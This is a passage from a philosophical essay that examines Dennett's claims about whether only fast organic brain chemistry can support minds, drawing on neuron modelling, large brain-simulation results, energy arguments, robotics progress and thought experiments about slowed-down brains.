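Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a conscious system must be alive. Dennett imagines robot builders using organic polymer muscles because motor noise interferes with the robot's hearing, or lining its artificial retinas with real rods and cones. If someone invented a cheap artificial network made of organic molecules, he thinks the builders should use that too, and he wouldn't consider it cheating. An engineer could use the chemistry as a building material in a machine that never grew, fed or reproduced.

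Dennett also seems to have changed his mind about how likely other materials were to work as well as the brain's. In 1987 he thought it unlikely that anything but a human brain could run the right programs. By 1994 he called it "conceivable, if unlikely" that other materials could not match the brain's speed and compactness. He still doubted that anyone would build a robot that was conscious in just the way we are, but mostly because it would cost too much.

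By then Dennett had joined a project that depended on artificial hardware being fast enough. A team at MIT under Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein was building Cog, a robot with a human-sized upper body that had to deal with people and objects in real time. Its eyes could fix on about three points a second, compared with four or five for ours. Its brain was roughly equivalent to 64 Macintosh II computers working in parallel. Dennett said the team was betting heavily that this would be enough, and that the project would fail if they were out by even a factor of ten. This doesn't contradict his bet on C-3PO, since Cog was meant to be far less capable. But the team hoped to learn what higher mental abilities require by making a robot cope with the real world, which makes little sense if only brain tissue can do so.

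### Chemistry that does more than save time

Dennett later gave brain chemistry a larger role in his view. In *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, Dennett (2000) wrote that early cognitive scientists had bet that they could ignore the brain's anatomy and chemistry, and were often wrong. The pattern of connections, the timing of spikes and the places where neuromodulators act all turned out to matter. Dennett disagreed with people who took these discoveries as defeats for functionalism. He argued that neurochemistry matters "because—and only because" the brain's chemical messengers have functional roles that make important differences.

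Many of these roles have little to do with speed, since neuromodulators often act slowly. This gives chemistry a larger part than it had in 1987, but it also makes that part easier for other materials to copy. An engineer copying such a role would have to spread a signal widely and make it last, which is a different problem from making it travel faster than molecules.

The same paper contains a candidate for the task Dennett left unnamed in 1994. Dennett supports a theory that information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for influence in the brain and becomes available to many processes at once, including memory and deliberate action. He calls this "fame in the brain" and insists that the availability is itself the conscious state, not the cause of some further experience. Block thinks there can be experience without this sort of availability. If Block is right, a machine could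 perform Dennett's task and we would still have to ask whether it felt anything.

Even if Dennett is right about the task, it may not require the brain's speed. He says the winning information must remain active just long enough to become available to a variety of processes. This would take longer in a system with slower parts, but the theory sets no limit in seconds. There is a time limit only if we add that the system must keep up with the world around it.

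### Neurons as agents

Dennett changed his account of neurons in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. He had long explained the mind by dividing it into simpler and simpler parts, until the parts were so stupid that a machine could replace them, and he used to think neurons were simple enough for this. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, quote him as saying in 2017 that proteins and other small parts inside a neuron are still "motiveless automata", but that neurons themselves play "more enterprising and idiosyncratic roles" than the obedient clerks he had imagined.

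Reviewers noticed the change. Kohn, in *Meme Streak*, says that Dennett had come to see the mind as less like a computer, because neurons descend from free-living cells and may still compete with one another for resources. Conscious Entities' *Dennett recants* (2017) calls it a remarkable change of heart and traces it partly to Terrence Deacon's work.

According to Gizmodo, Dennett admitted that he had been wrong about the brain but did not give up functionalism. He still thought that machines could replace the brain's simplest parts, but he now took those parts to be the molecules inside neurons rather than the neurons themselves. According to The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, he doubted that computers would soon understand anything because they lack autonomy and social practices, neither of which is a kind of material.

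Dennett did become more pessimistic again about replacing neurons with other materials in practice. Gessell and De Brigard say that, since at least 2003, he had held that other materials could replace neurons in principle but that probably none can in reality. This is close to the enabling claim, at least as a prediction about what anyone will manage to build. It no longer depends mainly on speed, because neurons might be hard to replace just because they are so complicated and adaptable. For example, Gessell and De Brigard mention that neurons can pass one another messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins. This may let an inactive neuron change as though it had been active. Discoveries like this make it more plausible that a simple model of a neuron leaves out something important, as Dennett supposed in 1987, but they don't show that what it leaves out is too fast to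 copy.

It is also unclear why the parts of a mind would have to be living cells to compete or adapt, since parts of a computer program can compete for memory or processing time. Dennett himself made a similar point in a reply to the biologist Tecumseh Fitch, quoted in New Savanna (2015). He accepted that neurons are complex agents that modify themselves, but saw their plasticity as the brain's way of getting something like a silicon computer's ability to take on an unlimited variety of temporary tasks. If that is what plasticity is for, it gives us little reason to think a computer would need living neurons.

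## Could brain chemistry be too fast for other materials to match?

The speed claim is true only if organic molecules can do the brain's work faster than any other material could. But individual chemical events in the brain are slow compared with electronic ones. The figures below are typical values, and actual values vary a good deal between cells and between chips.

| Event | Typical time |
|---|---|
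| A typical enzyme converts one molecule | 100 milliseconds |
| One of the fastest enzymes converts one molecule | 1 microsecond |
| A signal crosses a chemical synapse | 0.5 to 1 millisecond |
| A spike passes one point on an axon | 1 millisecond |
| A spike travels 10 cm along a thin axon with no insulating sheath | 100 milliseconds |
| A spike travels 10 cm along a thick, insulated axon | 1 to 2 milliseconds |
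| A transistor switches | 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) or less |
| A processor completes one clock cycle | 0.3 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) |
| An electrical signal travels 10 cm along a cable | 0.5 nanoseconds |

The enzyme figures matter most here because Dennett supposed that enzymes inside a neuron help to compute when it fires. Bar-Even and colleagues (2011), in *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme*, collected the published rates of many enzymes and found a median of about ten reactions a second. Only a few enzymes approach a million. An enzyme can't act until the right molecule bumps into it, and the reaction then takes time, whereas a transistor only has to move some electrons a very short way. Dennett expected molecules to outpace microchips because they are smaller, but transistors have shrunk since 1987 from about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) to tens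 of nanometres, not much larger than a big protein.

Neurons have an enormous number of molecules working at once. Suppose that each of the brain's 86 billion neurons contains a billion enzymes, that each enzyme completes ten reactions a second, and that every reaction counts as a step of computation. The brain would then perform nearly 10²¹ steps a second, almost a million times Sejnowski's estimate of 10¹⁵. Most of those reactions probably just keep the cell alive. Still, this version of the speed claim is the one worth testing. It depends on how much of the chemistry affects what a neuron does, not on how fast any one molecule is.

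### How far a molecule gets in a millisecond

Llinás objected that the results of molecular computing would spread through a neuron too slowly to be useful. A short calculation shows where he was right. A molecule in a liquid moves because its neighbours knock it about at random. Many of its steps cancel out, so the time it needs grows with the square of the distance. In three dimensions, the time to cover a distance x is roughly

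t ≈ x² / 6D

where D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how freely the molecule moves. For a small molecule, D is about 300 square micrometres a second. It therefore takes about half a millisecond to cover 1 micrometre, about 55 milliseconds to cover 10, and more than 5 seconds to cover 100. Proteins are much slower. With a D of 10, a protein takes about 17 milliseconds to cover 1 micrometre and 1.7 seconds to cover 10.

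Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bulbs on the branches (dendrites) that receive a neuron's incoming signals. A spine is usually less than a micrometre across, so a small molecule can reach any part of it during a single spike, and chemistry there can respond to individual spikes. A cell body is 10 to 20 micrometres across, which is too far for a small molecule to diffuse in a millisecond. But if the neuron fires five times a second, a small molecule could cross the cell body in the 200 milliseconds between spikes. Diffusion across the cell body could therefore influence how often a neuron fires, but not the exact moment of a spike.

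Molecular events can affect other parts of the cell through voltage as well as diffusion. When a molecule opens an ion channel, millions of ions a second can flow through it, and the resulting change in voltage spreads along the dendrite within a few milliseconds. A single molecule can therefore have a fast and powerful influence, which Llinás thought impossible. However, thousands of channels contribute to the voltage at any point. Different combinations of open channels can produce the same voltage, so a model that gets the voltage right can ignore most of the molecular detail behind it.

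The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how much computing a chemically informed model of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, might need. Small molecules mix across a micrometre in about half a millisecond, so the model could treat each micrometre of dendrite as a well-stirred compartment and update it every millisecond. A large cortical neuron has around 10,000 micrometres of dendrite, and the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. If every neuron were that large and each update took 100 operations, the model would need 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is 16,000 times Sejnowski's figure for the whole brain.

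Most cortical neurons are smaller than that, but 100 operations may be far too few for a compartment with a lot of chemistry in it. Averages also become unreliable in very small volumes. A small spine at rest contains only a handful of free calcium ions, so chance matters. A model can include this randomness by drawing random numbers, without tracking individual ions, but the draws require more computation.

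### How much does one neuron compute?

In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) measured how far a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex departs from this. They fed the model random patterns of incoming spikes and trained artificial neural networks, which are layers of simple adding units, to predict its output to the millisecond. Accurate prediction took networks of five to eight layers. One had seven layers of 128 units each, so it used nearly 900 units to model one neuron.

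Most of the complexity came from one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, a channel that passes current only if transmitter has bound to it and the voltage around it is already raised. Neighbouring synapses that are active together therefore have more effect than the sum of what each would do alone. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough to reproduce its behaviour.

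This supports Dennett's suggestion that a neuron does much more than add, but not his suggestion about enzymes. The extra computing came from ion channels responding to voltage, which simulations can handle. The experiment couldn't have found any other source, because the networks were copying a computer model that left out most of the slow chemistry inside a cell. The number of layers also depends on the kind of network, and a smaller one might do as well. The trained network ran much faster than the detailed model it copied, so predicting the output didn't require all of the detail.

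Recordings from living tissue also show complicated behaviour in dendrites. Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, studied slices of cortex surgically removed from patients. They found electrical events in the dendrites that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as the input grew stronger. In a model based on these recordings, a single dendrite could respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. This is beyond a unit that only adds its inputs, but a few transistors can do it.

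If one neuron is equivalent to hundreds of simple units, counts based on simple neurons are too low by a factor of hundreds. That is a serious correction to Sejnowski's estimate, but only a much larger one would cancel the speed advantage in the table above.

### Brain simulations against the clock

The fastest brain simulations use neurons with no shape. Each one has a single voltage, which incoming spikes raise or lower and which leaks back towards its resting value. The neuron fires when this voltage reaches a threshold. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) used neurons like these to simulate the cortex under one square millimetre of brain surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. On four commercial Graphcore processors, the simulation ran 22.7 times faster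 than real time. In 2019, a purpose-built machine called SpiNNaker could only just run the same model in real time.

Larger simulated networks run more slowly. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of patches of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. It ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics processors. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a network on the scale of a whole human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran 65 times slower than real time when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and almost 119 times slower when they fired about 30 times a second. Golosio and colleagues note that the human-scale system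 saves memory by not storing information about individual synapses.

The slowdown comes mostly from delivering spikes, not from arithmetic. In the simulation by Schöfmann and colleagues, updating the neurons took less time than any other stage, and going from four processors to eight reduced the speed from 22.7 times real time to 15.6 at best. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion simple neurons with 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second, only about 1 per cent of the nodes' peak. The average message between processes was 357 bytes, far too short to use the network efficiently. Feng and colleagues report nearly 50 minutes of computing but not how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so the slowdown can't be calculated from their result.

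Dennett's flat brain had the same trouble, because its signals had to take turns at the crossings. Computer chips are nearly flat, and thousands of simulated neurons share each cable, whereas a real neuron has its own fibre that branches through three dimensions to every cell it contacts. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on the same human-scale system, the brain's irregular structure is hard to simulate quickly on general-purpose machines but may be essential to how it works. So brains do have an advantage in real time, but it comes from their wiring rather than their chemistry.

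Electronic neurons can be fast enough. The BrainScaleS-2 chip contains circuits whose voltages behave like those of biological neurons but run about a thousand times faster. However, according to Schöfmann and colleagues, each chip has room for only 131,072 synapses, so the square millimetre of cortex they consider would need more than 2,000 chips.

### Adding shape and chemistry

Some simulations include neurons' branches and divide each neuron into many small compartments, each with its own voltage. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes an Allen Institute model from 2020 with about 52,000 such neurons from a mouse's visual cortex, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. By 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute and in Japan had simulated the whole mouse cortex this way, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of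 World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) gives the number of interconnected regions as 86. The researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 145,728 nodes according to Feng and colleagues.

Simulating one second of the mouse's brain activity took at most 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. He also said that the model left out plasticity (the brain's ability to change its own connections) and the effects of neuromodulators.

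The simulated neurons were simpler than their number of compartments suggests. They followed a "perisomatic" model, according to Neulite, the project behind the simulation software. In the Allen Institute's models of this type, the voltage-sensitive channels are in and around the cell body, and the dendrites conduct passively. The model therefore lacks dendritic events like the ones Gidon and colleagues recorded, and including them would have made it slower. The slowdown of 32 came from simulating neurons with realistic shapes but only part of their electrical behaviour and almost none of their chemistry.

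Simulating a cell's chemistry in detail is slow, even for a cell much smaller than a neuron. JCVI-syn3A is a bacterium with fewer than 500 genes, which biologists made by stripping a natural species down to little more than it needs to live and divide. Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has simulated its whole life cycle of about 105 minutes, including metabolism, DNA copying and cell division. A run took several days on two graphics processors, dozens of times longer than the living cell takes, even though the model simplified the chemistry considerably by treating many substances as evenly mixed.

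The bacterium is about 0.4 micrometres across. A neuron's cell body 15 micrometres across has about 50,000 times its volume, not counting dendrites. If the computing power needed grows in proportion to volume, simulating all 86 billion neurons would take more than 10¹⁵ pairs of graphics processors, and the simulation would still run dozens of times too slowly. If a mind depends on chemistry at this level of detail, and no simpler calculation can replace it, then Dennett's claim (D) is true of any digital computer that anyone knows how to build.

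The evidence on neurons gives little reason to think brain chemistry is too fast for other materials to match. The only fast connections between distant parts of a neuron are electrical, so most of the chemistry can affect behaviour from one moment to the next only through its effect on voltages and transmitter release. Slower chemistry also changes how readily neurons fire and how strongly they connect, but a computer has plenty of time to calculate those changes. Nobody has shown how simple the calculation can be. Finding out would require building a model with simplified chemistry and checking whether it behaves as the tissue does over minutes and days as well as milliseconds.

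(D) is also about digital computers simulating molecules one step at a time. The stronger claim in Dennett's 1994 argument excludes every inorganic material, and the slowness of simulating chemistry is no evidence for that. Simulating a glass of water molecule by molecule is also far too slow to keep up with real water, but another liquid can slosh as fast as water does without calculating anything.

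### Why passing 10¹⁵ is not enough

Fugaku can do more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 400 times Sejnowski's figure, and the part of LineShine that Feng and colleagues used has a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁸. These speeds alone don't show that computers have overtaken the brain or that Dennett was wrong.

But he had already allowed for the estimate being far too low. The rough figure of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ for the compartments of the cortex is beyond both machines, though only slightly beyond LineShine. Peak speed is also a poor guide to how fast a machine does a particular job. Feng and colleagues sustained about 24 times Sejnowski's figure while simulating neurons far simpler than real ones. Even a fast enough computer would need a program that does everything a human brain does. Nobody knows how to write one, so nobody can measure how many operations it would take.

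The slow simulations don't support Dennett either. They may model neurons in more detail than an artificial brain needs, and they run on machines designed for other purposes. Dennett's 100,000-fold gap has shrunk to about 100-fold for a human-sized network of simple neurons, and part of the rest comes from sending short messages inefficiently. Engineers can reduce this inefficiency without new physics, but how far is uncertain because adding processors sometimes makes things worse.

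### Thagard's argument from energy

A brain runs on about 20 watts, and the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that this makes its material matter. Real information processing depends on energy, he says, and energy depends on the material that supplies and uses it. He concludes that information processing depends on the material, so substrate independence is false. In his view, people who defend substrate independence with the theory of computation overlook this because the theory's abstract machines need no energy and have no time limit.

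Thagard doesn't offer this as a strict proof. He admits that "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next, and says he means only that changes in one thing cause important changes in the other. He also limits his conclusion to important real cases. His best evidence is the size of the difference in energy use. He cites an estimate that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would use half a gigawatt on ordinary computers, about as much as a nuclear power station produces.

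More recent hardware is more efficient but still uses far more energy than a brain. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses received one spike a second, delivering them would take 1.3 megawatts, or 65,000 times the power of a brain. This excludes the power used by the host computers and the energy needed to send spikes over the longer distances in a larger machine.

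The obvious reply is that a material can do the same job even if it uses more energy. *Against functionalism*, a dialogue on a web forum, compares a steel wing with a bird's wing, which both produce lift but need very different amounts of energy. Substrate independence doesn't require every material to sustain the right organisation equally efficiently. Thagard's premises show that a mind needs a material that can power it, but not that only one material can do so.

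Energy may still explain why every mind we know of is biological. An animal has to find its own food, and it couldn't find enough to run a brain that used a megawatt. Evolution could never have produced such a brain, but a power station could supply a machine with that much energy. The fact that something never evolved doesn't show that it can't work, since no animal has evolved a jet engine either.

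Thagard has a better case when energy affects speed. He points out that an animal that thinks too slowly will fail to recognise food or predators in time, and that fast processing uses more energy. Nearly all the energy a computer uses turns into heat. A megawatt in the volume of a human head would destroy the machine, so the builders would have to spread it over a large room, and its signals would have further to travel. This would bring back Dennett's requirement that the brain be compact, but distance alone doesn't explain why these machines are slow. A signal crosses 50 metres of cable in about a quarter of a microsecond, and Feng and colleagues report that a message takes about one microsecond for a single hop across LineShine's network, a thousandth of the duration of a spike. Heat is a more serious problem for a robot that has to carry its own brain and batteries, unless it can use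 a computer elsewhere.

Thagard also doubts that simulated thinking would be conscious. Poczobut, in *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* (Is consciousness independent of its substrate?), quotes him as saying that some future simulations might be conscious, but that it is equally plausible that they will not be, just as "simulations of ocean waves are not wet". His reason is that brains and computers differ in their mechanisms and energy use. But the wave comparison is the same kind as Searle's with simulated lactation, and it has little to do with energy, since a simulated wave wouldn't become wet if the computer used less power.

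Dennett later came to see neurons as competitors, which gives energy a different role. According to *questioning computationalism*, an essay on another forum, he suggested that neurons' need to work for their food might be essential to intelligence. The essay's first response is that software can imitate this competition, and that genetic algorithms have done so for decades by keeping the more successful of many rival solutions.

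### The C-3PO wager in 2026

Dennett bet that only an organic brain could control a robot like C-3PO, which both talks and gets around in a body. Machines have come much further with talking than with getting around.

Electronic hardware has turned out to be fast enough for conversation, at least. In ordinary conversation, people leave a gap of about a fifth of a second between speakers. OpenAI said in 2024 that GPT-4o answered spoken questions in about a third of a second on average, and talking to a machine at a natural pace has since become common. These systems usually run in distant data centres, but they still count against Dennett's bet, which covered control from a distance.

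It got there without simulating neurons in any detail. The networks behind these systems consist of simple adding units that have no ion channels or chemistry and don't produce spikes. Dennett said AI researchers were betting on this kind of simplification. The systems still make mistakes that no person would make, but these are rarely caused by slowness, and giving the machine more time often doesn't remove them.

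Bodily control is harder to judge, because the best results come from narrow tasks. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich described a drone called Swift that won races against three human champions, using only the sensors and computer it carried. A year later, a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 matches, beating every beginner but losing to every advanced player. Both machines react quickly enough to compete with people at these sports, but neither could do an everyday task such as making a bed.

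A body needs some fast control, but not all of its intelligence has to be fast. In 2025 the company Figure described a control system for humanoid robots with two networks. A large one interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second, and a small one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. The description is the company's own, but the design makes sense. People are similar, since their reflexes and practised movements correct a stumble long before they have thought about it.

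As of autumn 2026, no robot shown in public moves through unfamiliar places and deals with unfamiliar objects and people as capably as C-3PO, so nobody can yet claim the whole of Dennett's stake. Still, if speed were the obstacle, robots should do as well as people whenever a task allows them to take their time. A person can clear an unfamiliar kitchen slowly, but robots find that kind of job difficult even when they work slowly. They seem to lack reliable skills, good hands and enough experience of the physical world. For those reasons, Dennett might win his bet for years even if brain chemistry has no advantage in speed.

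## Would a much slower copy of a brain be conscious?

If brain chemistry matters only because it is fast, then it matters to consciousness only if consciousness needs speed. *Fast Thinking* contains a good test case, although Dennett used it to discuss minds in general. He imagines two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one is made of Searle's beer cans, tied together with string. Suppose the program does everything a human brain does. One second of processing on the fast machine would take about 11.6 days on the slow one, and a five-second thought would take about two months.

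If the twin had equally slow eyes and looked out of a window, a year would pass while it did about as much processing as a normal brain does in half a minute. On that scale, day and night would alternate nearly twelve times a second. People would come and go too quickly for it to see them, let alone talk to them.

A fast machine and its slow copy compute the same thing, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. For this reason, Dennett thinks we may call the fast one "literally a mind" but not the slow one. Only speed relative to the world matters to him, so the slow machine could also guide a body if the world were slow enough. He doesn't think that some special effect appears above a critical speed.

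Dennett mentions a suggestion that some people with Parkinson's disease who seem demented have brains that are normal except for being terribly slow. He says such slowness would be just as crippling as dementia. Even if so, nobody would conclude that these patients feel nothing. We can partly choose how to use the word "mind", and it may be reasonable to reserve it for things that can look after themselves. But we can't choose in the same way whether the slow copy is conscious.

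### Three claims about speed

Consciousness might depend on timing in at least three ways:

- **Minimum speed:** a conscious system must run at or above some absolute speed, whatever is happening around it.
- **Matched pace:** a conscious system must keep up with events in its environment.
- **Order and proportion:** the events inside a conscious system must happen in the right order and take the right amount of time relative to one another, but it makes no difference how many seconds they take.

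These claims differ on whether the slow twin is conscious, and two other cases help to distinguish them. In the first, a computer simulates both a brain and a virtual world a million times too slowly, so a simulated ball takes weeks to reach a simulated hand. The second is an ordinary person dreaming. The table assumes that if consciousness requires a minimum speed, the twin is slower than that.

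| Claim | Slow twin in our world | Slow brain in an equally slow virtual world | Dreaming brain at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Matched pace | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Order and proportion | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

We know something about dreaming brains but nothing about slowed copies of brains. In REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, people respond to very little around them and most of their muscles are paralysed. When woken, they usually report an experience. So the claim that consciousness requires a brain to keep pace with its surroundings is false as it stands.

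Someone could repair this view by saying that a dreamer can still keep pace with the world and would do so on waking. But it's hard to see why that unused ability should count when the twin's doesn't, since the twin could also keep pace with a slow enough world if someone connected it to one.

Another repair is to say that a dreamer keeps pace with the world of the dream. But the twin could dream too, and it would keep pace with its dream because both would be equally slow. It would then be conscious while it slept and stop being conscious when it woke up in our world, which is hard to believe.

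A defender might instead require that a brain has kept pace in the past, as every human dreamer's has. This would exclude a twin that had always been slow, but not a brain that grew up at normal speed and slowed down later. Keeping pace explains well why animals need fast brains, but it doesn't seem to make them conscious.

### The speed knob

Six years before *Fast Thinking*, Dennett had helped to explain why slow minds are hard to take seriously. In their reflections on Searle's paper in the anthology *The Mind's I* (1981), Douglas Hofstadter and Dennett describe the Chinese room as one setting of a machine for generating thought experiments. The machine has five knobs, which control the material of the simulation, its level of detail, its physical size, the size and nature of the "demon" who carries it out, and the demon's speed.

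Searle imagines a man in a room who uses paper and symbols to simulate concepts and ideas, performing one operation every few seconds. Hofstadter and Dennett imagine the simulated speaker as a woman who, with luck, would answer one question a century. They think her slowness is a large part of why we side with the man, who is our size and works at our speed, and ignore her.

The philosopher John Haugeland had proposed a thought experiment with very different settings. A woman's neurons can no longer send transmitters to one another, so a tiny demon races around her brain and stimulates each receiving cell just as the transmitter would have. He moves between synapses in trillionths of a second, so he never falls behind. Searle agreed that she still thinks, because her neurons keep the right causal powers and only need some help from the demon.

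Hofstadter and Dennett then enlarge her brain to the size of the Earth and slow the demon to human speed. They suggest that if we credited the whole system with understanding before these changes, we should still do so after them. If the demon must visit each of 100 trillion synapses once for every second of her life, and each visit takes three seconds, one second of her life takes nearly ten million years.

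The example works only if everything in her neurons slows down along with the demon. The voltage that a signal produces in a neuron leaks away within tens of milliseconds, so if only the demon slowed down, the effect of each visit would be gone long before the next. The brain would stop working, and its failure would show nothing about whether a slow brain can have experiences.

The knobs show that our intuitions depend on speed, but not which intuitions we should trust. We may dismiss the slow woman only because we can't imagine talking to her, or accept the fast one only because she behaves like us. The thought experiment's treatment of the slow woman also fits poorly with what Dennett wrote in 1987, when he was willing to deny that the slow twin had a mind, perhaps because he was then asking what could control a body.

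### Is there a minimum speed?

Some things do need a minimum speed. An aeroplane can't fly at walking pace, because the lift on its wings depends on how fast the air moves past them. Addition has no such requirement, since a sum that takes a year is still a sum. Someone who thinks consciousness has a minimum speed needs to identify something that consciousness requires and that depends on speed, as lift does in flight.

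A commenter on a forum post about Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* imagines two identical brains that undergo the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other, and thinks any plausible theory should give their experiences the same value. If halving a brain's speed never removes experience, then a brain slowed by 20 successive halvings, which runs about a million times slower, would still be conscious. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because experience could stop below some threshold speed, just as an aeroplane stays up through some reductions in speed and then stalls.

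The French philosopher Bergson might seem to support a minimum speed for consciousness. According to *System 0/1/2/3* (2025), a paper on cognition at several timescales, he thought we perceive change only within a certain window. He put the smallest unit of perception at about 2 milliseconds, while the growth of plants and the turning of the sky are too slow for us to experience directly. He saw this limit as making consciousness possible, not as a defect.

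But a time window can be specific to one kind of brain. If the slow twin has one, its shortest unit would last about 33 minutes, and the twin would see plants grow. Our inability to see them grow reflects how our speed compares with theirs, and doesn't show that a brain with a different window would have no experience.

Integrated information theory explicitly makes the unit of time depend on the system. Very roughly, it says that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts act as a whole that is more than their sum. In the version in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), the right unit of time for a system is the one that gives the highest rate of integration. If everything in a brain ran a million times slower, that unit would be a million times longer. The brain would integrate less information per second of clock time, but the same amount per unit of its own time.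 Under this theory, slowness therefore wouldn't rule out consciousness, though a digital computer might be ruled out on other grounds.

Animals differ in how fast they perceive, but by far too little to show whether a much slower copy of a brain would be conscious. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, reports that people stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes a second. A pied flycatcher, a small bird, stops at 146, and flies, dragonflies and honeybees stop at between 200 and 350. These rates differ by at most a factor of six, and they measure eyesight, which an animal might have without any conscious experience.

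### Humphrey's case for warm blood

In *Did Warm-Bloodedness Pave the Path to Sentience?*, the neuropsychologist Nicholas Humphrey gives speed a specific role in consciousness. He thinks that conscious sensation depends on feedback loops between the motor and sensory areas of the brain, in which activity settles into stable, repeating patterns called attractors. Faster nerve fibres would carry signals between the two areas more quickly. A shorter refractory period, the pause before a neuron can fire again, would let each cell rejoin the loop sooner.

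Humphrey says that each extra degree Celsius speeds up nerve signals by about 5 per cent and shortens the refractory period by roughly as much. When the ancestors of mammals and birds went from a body temperature of, say, 15°C to 37°C, their brain circuits would have become more than twice as fast. He adds that a steady temperature may have been essential, because an attractor might change shape if the speed of the signals kept varying. On this account, red looks the same from day to day partly because the brain stays at the same temperature.

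Humphrey also thinks warm blood gave animals a stronger sense of self, by freeing them from the temperature of their surroundings. He admits that he has no detailed model of the brain mechanism and calls warm blood's contribution a lucky accident. Still, he firmly concludes that only warm-blooded animals have phenomenal consciousness, so octopuses and bees do not, according to the summary of his Royal Institution lecture, *How did consciousness evolve?* (Humphrey, 2023).

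Humphrey's figures don't obviously support the part about speed. In a simple loop, a signal can keep circulating only if each cell has recovered by the time the signal returns. Warming shortens the travel time and the recovery time by about the same proportion, so a loop too short to sustain a signal when cold would still be too short when warm. In a long enough loop, the signal would complete more laps per second when warm, but this matters only if something else sets a deadline. If events outside the animal set it, Humphrey needs the matched-pace claim, which has difficulty explaining dreams.

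If he is right that the loops must be fast and steady, other ways of making them so should work as well. Thickening and insulating a nerve fibre speeds up its signals far more than warmth does. A bee's brain is only a few millimetres across, so even slow fibres can carry a signal from one side to the other in a few milliseconds. An electronic circuit is faster still, and a thermostat could keep its temperature constant.

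Humphrey seems to allow for this. According to the publisher's description of his book *Sentience*, from which the article comes, machines lack feeling "for now, but not necessarily for ever". De Weerd nevertheless lists him among the biological naturalists. If warm blood matters only because it makes circuits fast and reliable, it explains how some animals became conscious, but it isn't a requirement for everything else.

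### Cooling part of a brain

Experimenters can also slow down living brain tissue by cooling it. *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway* (2008) describes how Michael Long and Michale Fee fitted zebra finches with a tiny device that cooled a brain region called HVC. HVC sends commands to another region, RA, which drives the neurons that control the vocal organ. A finch repeats a song motif that lasts half a second to a second, with syllables of about a tenth of a second each.

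Cooling HVC by up to 6.5°C slowed the song in all ten birds, making the motif 17 to 45 per cent longer. Every timescale, from details within a syllable to the interval between motifs, stretched by about 3 per cent for each degree of cooling, though the silent gaps stretched slightly more than the syllables. The syllables still sounded nearly the same.

Cooling RA by as much as 10°C had no detectable effect on the timing of the song after Long and Fee accounted for the slight cooling it caused in HVC. They suggest that each group of neurons in HVC sets off the next, so cold would delay each step slightly and the delays would add up.

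So a brain process can run more slowly and still produce much the same pattern. This supports the idea that speed can change while organisation stays the same, but Long and Fee studied behaviour, and we don't know what the birds experienced. HVC helps to produce song and may have little to do with experience. The rest of the brain stayed at its normal speed, so the bird presumably still processed the sound of its slowed song at normal speed. Even the largest slowdown was less than one halving of speed, whereas the slow twin is 20 halvings slower than us.

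In *Functional Segregation of Cortical Regions Underlying Speech Timing and Articulation*, Long, Katlowitz and colleagues (2016) used a similar method on 16 patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients recited numbers or the days of the week while a probe cooled a patch of cortex. Cooling stretched some part of the speech timing at 10 of the 39 sites analysed and compressed it at 6 others. At some sites it made the speech less clear. People can say what they experience, but the study measured the timing and quality of the patients' speech, not whether their experience had changed.

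Cooling a whole brain does eventually remove consciousness. People with severe hypothermia usually pass out at a body temperature of around 28°C. By Humphrey's figure of 5 per cent a degree, their nerve signals would still travel at nearly two thirds of the normal speed. But cold disrupts the brain's organisation as well as slowing it, because it affects some processes much more than others and can stop cells from signalling properly. So hypothermia doesn't show that consciousness has a minimum speed not far below our own. To test for a minimum speed, someone would have to slow everything equally.

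### Are order and proportion enough?

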